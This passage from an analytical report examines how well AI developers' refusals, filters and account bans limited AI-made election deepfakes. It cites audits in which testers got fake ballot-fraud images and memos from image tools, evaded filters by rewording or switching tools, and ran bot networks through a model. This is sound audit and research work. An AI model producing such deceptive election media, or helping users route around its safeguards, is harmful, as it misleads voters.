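The number of refusals, labels or removals can rise while misuse stays the same. Someone who is refused 50 times before a reworded request works adds 50 refusals to the count and still gets a deepfake. A platform can label millions of harmless AI holiday pictures and miss the cloned voice of a candidate. Facebook began removing older posts on 12 January 2021, nearly a week after the Capitol riot. It took down 1,416, but Goldstein and colleagues estimated that this prevented less than 1% of future engagement because people had already seen the posts.

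A drop in removals is equally hard to interpret. After Meta loosened its rules in early 2025, removals fell by as much as half in some categories. The company reported that the amount of rule-breaking content stayed largely unchanged in most areas, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Many of the earlier removals may have done little, but the evidence for this comes from Meta, which also chose the rules and counted the violations.

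Better measures are based on exposure. Facebook (2019) explained that its prevalence metric counts views of violating content because harm comes from people seeing it. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2.6-million-post study, proposes measuring "prevented dissemination", the engagement a post was predicted to receive minus what it had received when it disappeared. By this measure, removals prevented 24–30% of the removed posts' predicted engagement. Most of those posts were spam, so the result indicates Facebook's speed but not how it handles political fakes. The measure also covers only *t*, and not how much misuse the company never noticed or how much came back.

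A before-and-after comparison can capture all four quantities at once if the evaluator can estimate what would have happened without the intervention. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues used a comparative interrupted time series, which looks for a break in a trend at the date of a policy and checks it against a comparison series. Facebook removed anti-vaccine content during the pandemic, along with some pro-vaccine content, but the researchers saw no decrease in overall engagement with anti-vaccine material.

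The comparison has to cover a long period because early improvements can reverse. After Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, toxicity dropped sharply, but the improvement began to fade within days. Six months later, toxicity was higher than before the intervention, according to *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022).

By 2026, 26 American states regulated deepfakes in election communications, up from five in 2023, so evaluators can compare states with and without such laws. But the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, considers most of the laws too new for anyone to measure their deterrent effect. An evaluator would compare how much misuse changed in each group. If deceptive ads per race fell from ten to eight in states with a new law but rose from ten to twelve in similar states without one, the estimated effect would be four fewer ads per race.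 That estimate assumes both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which may not be true if states pass laws just after a scandal. The comparison can also be distorted because a post made in one state can reach voters in another.

Audits isolate one part of the formula. Researchers can upload test clips to a platform and count how many it labels, or send a model requests it should refuse. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for making fake evidence of election fraud, and most refused, its vice president Lawrence Norden explains in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Such audits estimate *d* for the requests the auditors thought of. They don't measure how many people who make political fakes use those chatbots, or where those people go after a refusal.

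Experiments give the clearest evidence, because randomly assigned groups differ only by chance before the intervention. A messaging service could limit forwarding in a random half of its chat groups and compare how far messages spread in each half. Usually only the company can run such an experiment, and it would not see material that moved to a competitor. Some experiments would also be unethical, so Truong and colleagues simulated the spread of illegal posts instead of releasing real ones.

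Reducing people's exposure to political content does not always change how they vote. Simon and Altay cite an experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, and report that it found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. The ads were ordinary campaign material, so the result doesn't rule out harm from a message giving a fake polling date, but it is a reason to assess exposure and persuasion separately.

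### Is distribution the bottleneck?

If it's much harder to spread a deceptive clip than to make one, stopping people from making clips with AI will achieve little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in 2023 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. Together with their later work and that of Simon and Altay, it comes down to five premises:

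1. Content can influence voters only if they see it.
2. Getting content seen costs far more than making it.
3. Generative AI lowers the cost of making content but not of distributing it.
4. People could already make the same deceptive items cheaply without AI.
5. Misinformation works mainly on people who are inclined to believe it, and they already have plenty.

If the argument is right, *s* in the chokepoint formula is close to 1 for model developers, because people could use Photoshop or an old video if every AI company refused to help them. Platforms are better placed to intervene because misleading media needs an audience, however it was made.

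Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is a fake picture from 2023 of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred together. They think it spread because the account that posted it had bought a blue check on Twitter and looked like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well.

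*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. It classified each case by whether its maker intended to deceive. For each deceptive case, it estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor.

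Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. Of 22 campaign uses, 19 seemed intended to improve campaign material. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Each deceptive case could be replicated for no more than a few hundred dollars. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams, and without them 35 of 74 cases (47%) were deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in an earlier version that most AI use was not deceptive, which they later corrected.

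The review is good evidence that the best-known fakes of 2024 did not depend on AI, but weaker evidence about misuse in general. Its cases came from a list of known incidents, and the review acknowledges that many may be missing. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes a separate archive that researchers built from campaigns' own material, partly because press coverage concentrated on the most harmful deepfakes and on national politicians. Intent is also a matter of judgement, and the review's cost estimates are for one item at a time.

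The cost per item matters much more to someone who wants a thousand custom fakes. At $300 each without AI, they would cost $300,000, far more than most local campaigns could afford. With AI, they might cost about $1,000 in total. Simon and Altay reply that volume alone achieves little, because attention is limited and most people get their news from a few sources they trust. In the 2025 Canadian election, AI images on X made up a far smaller share of views than of posts, which supports their argument.

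But volume can also make distribution easier, which contradicts the third premise. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that varied captions from ChatGPT helped get a hashtag trending because fact-checkers notice repeated text and call it spam. Distribution depends partly on avoiding detection, which AI makes easier. Daepp and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a real consensus in posts varied by AI than in identical posts.

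AI can now also do some of the distribution. In 2025 Anthropic found an operation that used its model Claude to manage over 100 bot accounts, which spread and boosted political content in several countries, according to CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) predicts that groups of AI agents will imitate public agreement far better than older botnets, which mostly repeated the same messages. That is largely a forecast, but the Anthropic case shows that the third premise now has exceptions. The accounts still need real followers, which AI does not automatically supply.

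Language used to be a barrier to foreign operations. Taiwanese fact-checkers could recognise Chinese influence campaigns by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, which AI now helps operators avoid. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, described accounts that argued on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in English about American politics, faster and more fluently than real people could translate. Working in several languages makes an existing network of accounts useful in more countries. The gain is smaller where models have had little training text. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, suggests that gaps in language and training data may limit fully automated operations there.

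Personalised persuasion is a more serious challenge to the idea that people believe only what they want to. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots can change minds on subjects such as conspiracy theories and vaccines. They add that participants in these experiments were paid, and that chatbots did not necessarily do better than the best existing messages. They also cite a 2025 finding that traditional campaigning is still much easier to expand than chatbot persuasion, because someone has to get voters to talk to the chatbot. This evidence weakens the fifth premise but supports the second.

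The fifth premise has other limits. Kapoor and Narayanan say that it may apply best to polarised, close races in which the main parties can reach voters equally well. Voters can also act on a false polling date without wanting to believe it. Daepp and colleagues found that campaigns can get around the limits on distribution by hiring influencers, paying content farms or messaging voters directly on encrypted apps. Distribution still costs money, but the platforms don't control all of it.

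Cloned audio is the hardest case for the bottleneck argument. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice urged Democrats to save their votes for the general election. The recording reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make (Brennan Center, *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*, 2024). Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. That is true of a fixed recording, but an impersonator has to be found and paid, and could later tell investigators who hired them.

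Live calls differ from posts because platforms can't remove or demote them. In their 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan treated real-time voice cloning as a new capability and noted that scams don't need wide distribution to do harm. The same is true of a caller who uses a clone of a party leader's voice to give a few dozen volunteers the wrong instructions on polling day. A voice-cloning company may be the only business that handles the caller's words before the volunteers hear them.

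## Refusals and account bans by model developers

A model developer can stop political misuse by refusing a request, so that nobody sees the clip, or by closing the account of a user whose requests reveal a harmful operation. The developer decides whether to refuse based on one request, often only a sentence or two long. Evidence for a ban takes time to build up, and the user has usually published something by then.

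### How a developer stops a request

A usage policy is the rules that customers accept when they sign up. For the 2024 elections, OpenAI (2024) prohibited chatbots that pose as candidates or government bodies, and apps that mislead people about when, where or whether they can vote. It also prohibited apps for political campaigning and lobbying, because it did not yet know how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion. A policy can't block a request by itself, but staff use it to decide what the technical measures should enforce, and it gives the company grounds for closing an account. Firms that build apps on the model must also follow it, though some don't.

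Developers also train models to decline certain requests by giving them many examples and adjusting their weights until they do so. A trained model responds to the meaning of a request, so it can decline one worded in a way nobody anticipated, and it can consider a reason the user gives. But training makes refusals more likely without guaranteeing them, and the model declines only what its developer considered harmful.

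Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had such a gap. It was the only chatbot that wrote all 100 prompts for fake election evidence in the Brennan Center's test. It warned that some could lead to civil unrest, but added that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that Grok was probably drawing on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Those instructions ruled out activities such as helping to build a nuclear bomb but did not mention elections. In a later run, Grok left out the remark about disallowed activities but still wrote the prompts.

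Filters are separate programs that check a prompt before it reaches the model, or check the resulting picture or recording before the user receives it. Filters that check the output can catch things the user never mentioned, which matters because image tools add details of their own. Norden said the tools his team tested often added government seals and real officials that nobody had asked for, which made the fakes more convincing.

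A block on named people is the easiest measure to build, since software only has to compare the prompt with a list of names. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) measured how such blocks worked on three image services in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts for photographs. They sent all 400 to each service every week from early August to the end of November 2024, a total of 7,200 requests per service.

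OpenAI's image model, DALL·E 3, blocked 17% of requests for pictures of politicians. OpenAI's software rewrote the rest before the image model received them. For example, it changed Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, to "a Caucasian male politician". Only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, so fewer than 1% of all requests reached the image model with a name, although 83% were not blocked. An audit of refusals has to examine what users finally get, because counting only error messages would have missed most of OpenAI's protection.

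Staff and automated systems can review everything an account has done. A request to translate a paragraph is unremarkable, but the same account may also have asked for twenty invented biographies and a schedule for posting under each name. Even then, the evidence can be ambiguous. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls into a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on its context.

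### Candidates and ballot boxes

If a user asks for a photograph of a named Senate candidate in handcuffs, the developer can tell from the name that the picture could harm a real person, and removing the name makes the picture useless as a smear. A request for a photograph of a woman pushing a stack of envelopes into a ballot drop box names no one. A county might want that picture for a training manual, or a news site might want it for an article about voting rules. Many American states let people return ballots for relatives, so even a genuine photograph need not show a crime. The deception would come from the caption, which the user adds after leaving the developer's service.

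Refusing all such requests would block many legitimate ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that users make a million requests for pictures of voting, and 1% of them are meant to deceive. A filter that stops 80% of the deceptive requests and wrongly stops 10% of the others would refuse 8,000 deceptive requests and 99,000 innocent ones, or about twelve innocent requests for every deceptive one. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's practice of returning a cartoon when someone asks for a scene of election interference. A cartoon can still illustrate a training manual, but nobody would mistake it for a record of a real event.

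Blocks on names cover only the people a developer chooses to list. Stability AI, one of the other two services in the 2024 audit, blocked almost none of the prompts until two weeks before the election. From then until two weeks after the vote, it blocked about 64% of them, with no clear change in its policy. In that period it blocked 96% of prompts about people on the two presidential tickets but 31.5% of prompts about the other politicians (the sitting president and three governors and senators). Prompts about candidates for a state legislature or a school board would presumably be blocked even less often. A developer could add thousands of these candidates to its list, but many share their names with private citizens, so the software would also refuse harmless requests, such as someone asking for a picture of a friend.

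Blocking was also inconsistent. Across all three services, only three prompts were blocked in every weekly round. OpenAI blocked one that described Kamala Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden. Stability AI blocked the other two, one mentioning drugs and sex and the other sexual harassment. All three came from published headlines, so a news outlet illustrating its own story would have been refused too. A filter that blocks a prompt one week and allows it the next will deter a casual user but only delay a persistent one.

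### A quarter of a million refusals

OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden or Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 US election. The company published the estimate three days after the vote as an early result of its safeguards. It is still one of the few figures on refusals that any developer has released.

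The count of refused requests is good evidence that many people wanted pictures of these five politicians from this one tool, but it shows little about harm. The rule at the time covered all images of real people, so a request for Trump riding a dinosaur counted the same as a request for Trump under arrest. The count also does not show whether users then gave up, used an old photograph or opened another app. Half of the known election deepfakes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's review involved no intent to deceive, and the harmless share was quite possibly higher among requests to a chatbot for a picture of a president.

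The number of refusals is a poor measure of success because it depends on the company's rules as well as on demand. OpenAI loosened its limits on images in 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* describes a later test in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. ChatGPT agreed for about half of them, including Vance, Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. A company that relaxes its rules will report fewer refusals while its users make more pictures of politicians, so outsiders can't tell from the count alone whether a drop in refusals reflects fewer requests or looser rules.

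### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center tested text and media separately between February and August 2026. For the text tests, researchers posed as users sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, basing their personas on the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers. They presented six chatbots with false claims, such as that voting machines had been rigged or that noncitizens were voting in large numbers. All six rejected the claims, even under repeated pressure. Norden had feared that the chatbots would accept them, since chatbots tend to agree with users.

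The answers were firm, but half contained an error or a bad citation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one case in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing a single election worker. Claude then added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

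Media tools did much worse. Every one the researchers tried produced convincing false images, video or audio. These showed a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo on official-looking letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters, among other things. Most of the chatbots failed to recognise such fakes as AI-generated, including ones they had made themselves.

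The contrast between text and pictures probably has several causes. A false claim about voting machines is false whoever asks about it, and the models learned from an internet full of rebuttals. Norden pointed out that election conspiracy theories repeat the same few themes from one election to the next. A request for a picture, however, makes no claim that a model could check. The 100-prompt test supports this explanation, because the researchers stated what they wanted the prompts for, and most chatbots recognised the purpose and declined. An image tool that receives one of those prompts without that stated purpose has only a description of a scene.

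Some tools declined only in part. A tool from the video company Runway, when asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. Ahmed argues that anyone could easily reverse so small a change, and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. Versions of the same product also behaved differently. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label saying it was fictional, while a faster version was less strict.

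The researchers reran their image prompts in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement at only one of six companies. Two tools had become easier to misuse and three had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Tool | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
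| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons in response to election-fraud prompts, in faster and slower versions alike, or refused |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused in April to make a fake executive order restricting mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

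ChatGPT's improvement is the best evidence that a developer can fix this problem when it decides to. OpenAI picked out a category of scene and changed the style of every picture in it, without needing to detect which users meant to deceive. Gemini and Meta AI got worse within about six months, as the election approached, so a good result in one test does not guarantee that the next version will do as well.

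These tests show that a determined tester can get fakes from every tool. Norden said each tool produced "at least a decent number", which does not establish how often it refused, and the testers chose prompts they expected to be revealing. The tests also did not measure how many voters saw such images.

### Why NewsGuard found the opposite

On 28 October 2026, a week before the midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images advancing false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tries (*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). This result seems to contradict the Brennan Center's praise.

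The most likely explanation is that the prompts differed. The Brennan Center asked for scenes of fraud and forged documents about voting, which OpenAI had promised to turn into cartoons. NewsGuard asked for false and embarrassing images of candidates. A picture of a candidate doing something disgraceful shows no election interference and does not obviously discourage anyone from voting, so it can fall outside the rule. If that is right, by late 2026 OpenAI had become strict about images of voting and lenient about images of candidates, the reverse of its position in 2024.

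The two audits may also have tested different versions. NewsGuard tested a generator it described as new, while the Brennan Center had finished its October round by the 22nd and may have tested an older model. Developers replace image models often enough that two careful audits in the same month can test different models under the same name. Nobody can say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for until someone runs both sets of prompts on the same version on the same day.

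Earlier figures are also hard to compare. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, ran 40 prompts on each of four image generators. The prompts covered candidates, such as Biden in a hospital bed, and voting, such as ballots in a dumpster. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs. NewsGuard's later audits found higher rates. In a test published in October 2025, OpenAI's video app Sora 2 made realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora*). In another published that December, Google's Nano Banana Pro made images for all 30 claims tested (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*).

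These audits, conducted from 2024 to the week before the midterms, show that a person who wanted a false political image could usually get one from a leading company's product. They don't establish a steady climb from 41% to 100%, because each tested different claims, and the one for Google's tool included false claims about health and consumer brands. The samples were also small, and 16 successes in 20 tries is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

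A tool that restricts depictions of public figures can still readily generate false events. In the Tow Center's test of six tools, Sora was the strictest about showing public figures at a protest, but in the same season Sora 2 complied with four in five of NewsGuard's requests to depict false claims.

### Catching operators afterwards

Account bans can disrupt operations that refusals would not stop. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced that the company had banned a cluster of accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the operators used AI to write posts that made the institute look respectable, and that the institute published a fake index of national "sovereignty" that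 favoured Russian views. The operation made no dramatic deepfakes, and any single request, such as one for a short post about a think tank's new ranking, would have looked ordinary. The hidden sponsor became apparent only when the accounts were considered together.

However, the material is usually public by the time a developer bans an account. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies influence operations, as saying that the stories seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets published them. Closing the accounts prevented further stories, but it could not withdraw those already published, which readers had no reason to doubt. The same limit would apply to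 fake recordings.

OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes an earlier Iranian case, in which accounts wrote articles and comments about American and British politics during 2024. When OpenAI banned the accounts, their work was already on five websites and in the posts of more than a dozen fake personas on X. Microsoft had publicly identified some of those websites before OpenAI acted. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported that the company had closed five more accounts whose output had appeared on sites and profiles linked to the same operation and to another Iranian one it had disrupted in 2024.

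Under the chokepoint formula, a ban prevents only the exposure that an operation has yet to gain. Suppose an operation would have published 200 equally popular items, and the developer closes its accounts after 100. The ban can prevent at most half of the total exposure. If the operators open new accounts and publish 60 of the remaining 100 items, the reduction falls to 20%.

Refusals and bans may have had little exposure to prevent. After the 2024 vote, OpenAI said it had seen no US election influence operation attract viral engagement or build a lasting audience by using its models. That May, when the company exposed several operations, including an Israeli one with some activity aimed at India's elections, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo attributed their limited reach to the difficulty of distribution (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's post-election statement is plausible and fits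 the other evidence from 2024, but it comes from the company whose tools were in question and covers only operations that the company found. It also doesn't rule out smaller harms, such as a false story in a local paper misleading a few thousand readers.

If the operations were failing on their own, the bans prevented little misuse and were valuable mainly for what investigators learned. After OpenAI shared its findings on the STORM-2035 accounts, Meta confirmed that an Instagram profile belonged to the Iranian network. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of another covert network asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that disclosed how they thought about operational security. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage replies on several social media platforms. Such evidence can help a platform find accounts it would otherwise have missed,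 so a developer's ban may do more good by helping platforms remove accounts than by denying operators the tool.

OpenAI added a temporary team for the midterms, the Election Operations Center, which the press called a war room. It was to stay open until officials had counted every vote, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, said it brought teams together to respond quickly to new problems and enforce policies. Anthropic also announced election safeguards. Social media companies had set up similar rooms for earlier elections, and Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called the approach an old playbook.

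A war room can shorten the gap between a report of misuse and a ban, which helps in the last days of a campaign, when removals quickly become less useful. But news of OpenAI's war room came on 28 October, six days before election day, when many Americans had already voted early. For a fake made in September, staff could close the maker's account and warn platforms, but they could not remove copies from other companies' services. Opening and staffing a war room is not evidence that misuse fell. That evidence would have to include how many operations it caught, how long each had been running and how many people had seen the output.

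### Where refused users go

The easiest way to get around a refusal is often to use a different tool. The clearest evidence comes from the 2024 audit, which tested the same prompts on three services in the same weeks. The services rarely blocked the same prompt. StarryAI, an art app, neither blocked nor rewrote any of its 7,200 requests. It used a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, an open model released by Stability AI. In the last two weeks of the campaign, Stability AI was blocking most requests for pictures of politicians on its own service, while StarryAI was generating them with a modified version of Stability AI's model.

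Rules did not become more uniform later. Grok allowed every figure that the Tow Center tried, while Sora refused most of them. Even if six cautious services each refused 80% of deceptive requests, independently of one another, a user who tried all six would still succeed 74% of the time. If one of the six refused nothing, the user would always succeed, however strict the other five were. Improving a good filter therefore reduces misuse less than bringing a lax service up to the common standard, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on someone's own computer.

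None of this establishes how many refused users switch. Greene and colleagues say they cannot speak to how people used such images in politics, and neither the Brennan Center nor NewsGuard followed real users after a refusal. OpenAI cannot know where users went after it rejected their 250,000 requests. Estimating the substitution rate, *s*, would require something like a panel of volunteers who let researchers record their activity across several apps, or a sudden change at one company, such as Stability AI's block in October 2024, that shows up in another company's traffic.

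Without a measurement of substitution, the best evidence is the behaviour of known operators, which is mixed. The Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models was already spreading its work across tools, so losing one would have hindered it little. But accounts tied to the Iranian networks turned up on ChatGPT again after OpenAI had exposed them, although the operators could have downloaded open-weight language models for free and used them without any risk of a ban. They evidently thought the better or more convenient tool was worth the risk of discovery. Switching tools has drawbacks even for a state's operatives, and a person with a passing urge to fake a picture of a ballot box may give up after getting a cartoon or a refusal.

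## Apps, campaign studios and model hosts

Many people make political media through intermediaries and never deal with a model developer. These intermediaries include apps that pass their customers' requests to someone else's model, voice-cloning and face-swapping services, studios that make videos to order, and sites where people share models. Some of these businesses learn things that a developer rarely can, such as who is paying and what the clip is for.

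Apps, campaign studios and model hosts mostly use ordinary commercial controls. A business can check who its customers are, write limits into its contracts and ask for proof that a person agreed to have their voice cloned. A model-sharing site can delete a model. The developer of the underlying AI model can also block an app that breaks its rules, which cuts off all of the app's customers at once. Indonesia's election of 14 February 2024 tested the developer's power to block apps, five weeks after OpenAI updated its rules to prohibit campaign use.

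### Indonesia's cuddly general

Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's defence minister, had lost two presidential races as a fiery nationalist. The army had dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he denies. In his third run, which he won by a landslide, his campaign presented him as *gemoy*, Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. Artists used Midjourney, an American image generator, to draw him as a chubby-cheeked cartoon making finger hearts and cradling his cat. The cartoon appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers across the country, according to Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024).

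OpenAI and Midjourney both prohibited using their tools for political campaigns. Yet nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that OpenAI's models powered many of the tools in use, and all three camps in Indonesia's presidential race had some. Prabowo's volunteer arm launched a platform, PrabowoGibran.ai, on which 15,000 "cyber troop" volunteers could track online sentiment and share AI art. Its coordinator, Anthony Leong, said it ran on OpenAI technology and in-house software. Anies Baswedan's team had a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about his policies, and Ganjar Pranowo's had a dashboard that predicted talking points.

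The most ambitious tool was Pemilu.AI, built by the political consultant Yose Rizal on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It combined demographic data with material from social media and news sites, then wrote speeches, slogans and posts for a particular constituency. Most candidates chose to come across as "humble" and "religious". Rizal said he had sold the service to 700 legislative candidates, a figure Reuters could not confirm.

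### Why the ban did not bind

The candidates were Rizal's customers, and only Rizal was a customer of the AI companies. An AI company in that position receives a stream of requests from one business account, each for a few paragraphs about a district's concerns. To enforce its rule, OpenAI would have had to find out what the business sold. The business's name was a clue, since *pemilu* is Indonesian for general election, but someone had to notice it.

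Rizal said he had worked closely with Microsoft, which hosted Pemilu.AI on its Azure cloud service, to make sure the app complied with regulations. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure. If Pemilu.AI got GPT-4 that way, which Reuters did not establish, OpenAI may have had no Pemilu.AI account to inspect.

Midjourney's customers were even harder to recognise as part of a campaign, because the company would have seen only an artist asking for a cartoon version of a man in a picture. Prabowo's side had commissioned a married couple, Adriansyah and Lusi Yulistia, to make some of the art. Lusi acknowledged that Midjourney limited political content, but said she used it only to apply a certain theme to an original photo.

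The rules were also open to argument. Rizal said Pemilu.AI did not create campaigns and only supported "the decision-making process of candidates". That claim is weak, since the software writes slogans, but a company must decide such cases one at a time. Duffy (2024) argued in *AI in Context*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Midjourney's ban on trying to influence an election was more a statement of values than an enforceable rule. When she searched for Midjourney and political campaigns, the top results were advertisements for services that would help people use Midjourney for campaigning.

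Reuters identified several of the Indonesian tools to OpenAI, which said it was investigating and that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election. Leong and Rizal had both said on the record that they used its technology. Vendors sometimes exaggerate the technology they use, but it is more likely that the review was narrow or that OpenAI could not trace the use of its models through intermediaries. Reuters reported no suspensions in Indonesia.

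A suspension might have achieved little anyway. Rizal was already trying a version of Pemilu.AI on Google's AI, after Google's sales team approached him. Google told Reuters that it did not restrict political campaigning with Bard, its chatbot at the time, beyond a ban on misinformation. Almost all text tools like his would probably have switched to another company's model if suspended.

### Was the avatar misuse?

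The cartoon of Prabowo was a soft fake. Nobody could have mistaken it for a photograph, and his campaign openly used it to promote him. The objection is that it made young voters overlook his past. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that she would vote for him mainly because he was *gemoy* (cute). But a hired illustrator could have drawn the same image, and campaigns have long paid for flattering pictures. Nuurrianti Jalli and Maria Monica Wihardja, in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, consider the effect of such images harder to judge than that of deepfakes. That is a good reason to study them, but it does not make them deceptive.

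Other clips in the same election did deceive people. Jalli and Wihardja report a face-to-face survey in which interviewers showed respondents two of them. In a video meant to impress Muslim voters, Prabowo appeared to give a speech in Arabic, and 28% believed he had given it. In a recording, Surya Paloh, a party chairman, seemed to scold Anies, and 18% believed the conversation had happened. About a fifth had already come across each clip.

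In the same survey, 14.5% thought Golkar's video of the long-dead Suharto was authentic, although the party had labelled its clips as AI-generated. Some may have taken it for an old recording. A Golkar official told Reuters that the party had used Midjourney and the imaging app Leonardo AI to create his image, and ElevenLabs' software, combined with in-house technology, for his voice. Any of these three outside companies could in principle have refused to produce its part of the clip.

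Nobody has established which tools produced the Arabic speech or the Paloh recording, so it is unclear whether an enforced campaign ban would have stopped them. It would have stopped Anies's policy chatbot. A ban on campaigning mostly catches people who admit to campaigning, and someone forging a private conversation has no reason to admit it. The failure of the rules probably did limited harm in this election. Aribowo Sasmito, co-founder of the fact-checking group Mafindo, told Reuters that there was less disinformation than in 2019.

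### The bot that OpenAI did stop

In January 2024, four days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a voice bot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman running for president. We Deserve Better, a political action committee supporting Phillips, had hired Delphi to build the bot, which anyone could talk to at Dean.Bot. Delphi took the bot down after the suspension.

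OpenAI said the developer, Delphi, had been "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without consent, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Delphi said it had mistakenly thought the bot was acceptable. NY1 (2024), a New York news channel, reported that this was the first known case of OpenAI restricting AI use in a political campaign, and that the bot carried a disclaimer saying it was not the real Phillips.

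The case shows that withdrawing access works quickly when an app has a public address, uses a candidate's name and runs on one supplier's model. But such enforcement can be poorly matched to the danger. Dean.Bot disclosed that it was artificial, while the robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice that went out the same weekend did not. The suspension also may not have been final, since a brief report, *Openai banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, said the committee planned to try again with an open-source alternative.

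OpenAI has since defined its ban more precisely. Its 2026 *Political Campaigning Restrictions* applied the ban to "scaled campaign messaging" in text, audio or pictures that argues, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under that wording, Rizal would have had a hard time defending an app that wrote speeches for hundreds of candidates. But the definition does not help OpenAI see what an app's customers are doing.

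Campaigns have kept adopting chatbots regardless. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters may receive false information, or promises that the campaign does not endorse. Prabowo's team withdrew a chatbot soon after launching it in December 2023 because it had said that Indonesia's state ideology has seven pillars instead of five.

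### Studios that turned work down

A studio that makes videos to order is best placed to know what a client intends, because the client has to explain the job to a person. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose company is The Indian Deepfaker, told Sky News that 45 to 50% of the requests he received before India's 2024 election were unethical. Some clients wanted a rival's face put into a controversial video. According to Index on Censorship, others asked for fake audio of opponents blundering through speeches, or for opponents' faces on explicit images.

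Some politicians asked for fakes of themselves. In Open's *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes*, Jadoun recalls a call from a politician in another state whose genuine sex video was about to leak. The politician wanted a deepfake version of it. Campaign teams also asked for deliberately poor fakes of their own candidates, which they could use to discredit damaging footage if it surfaced.

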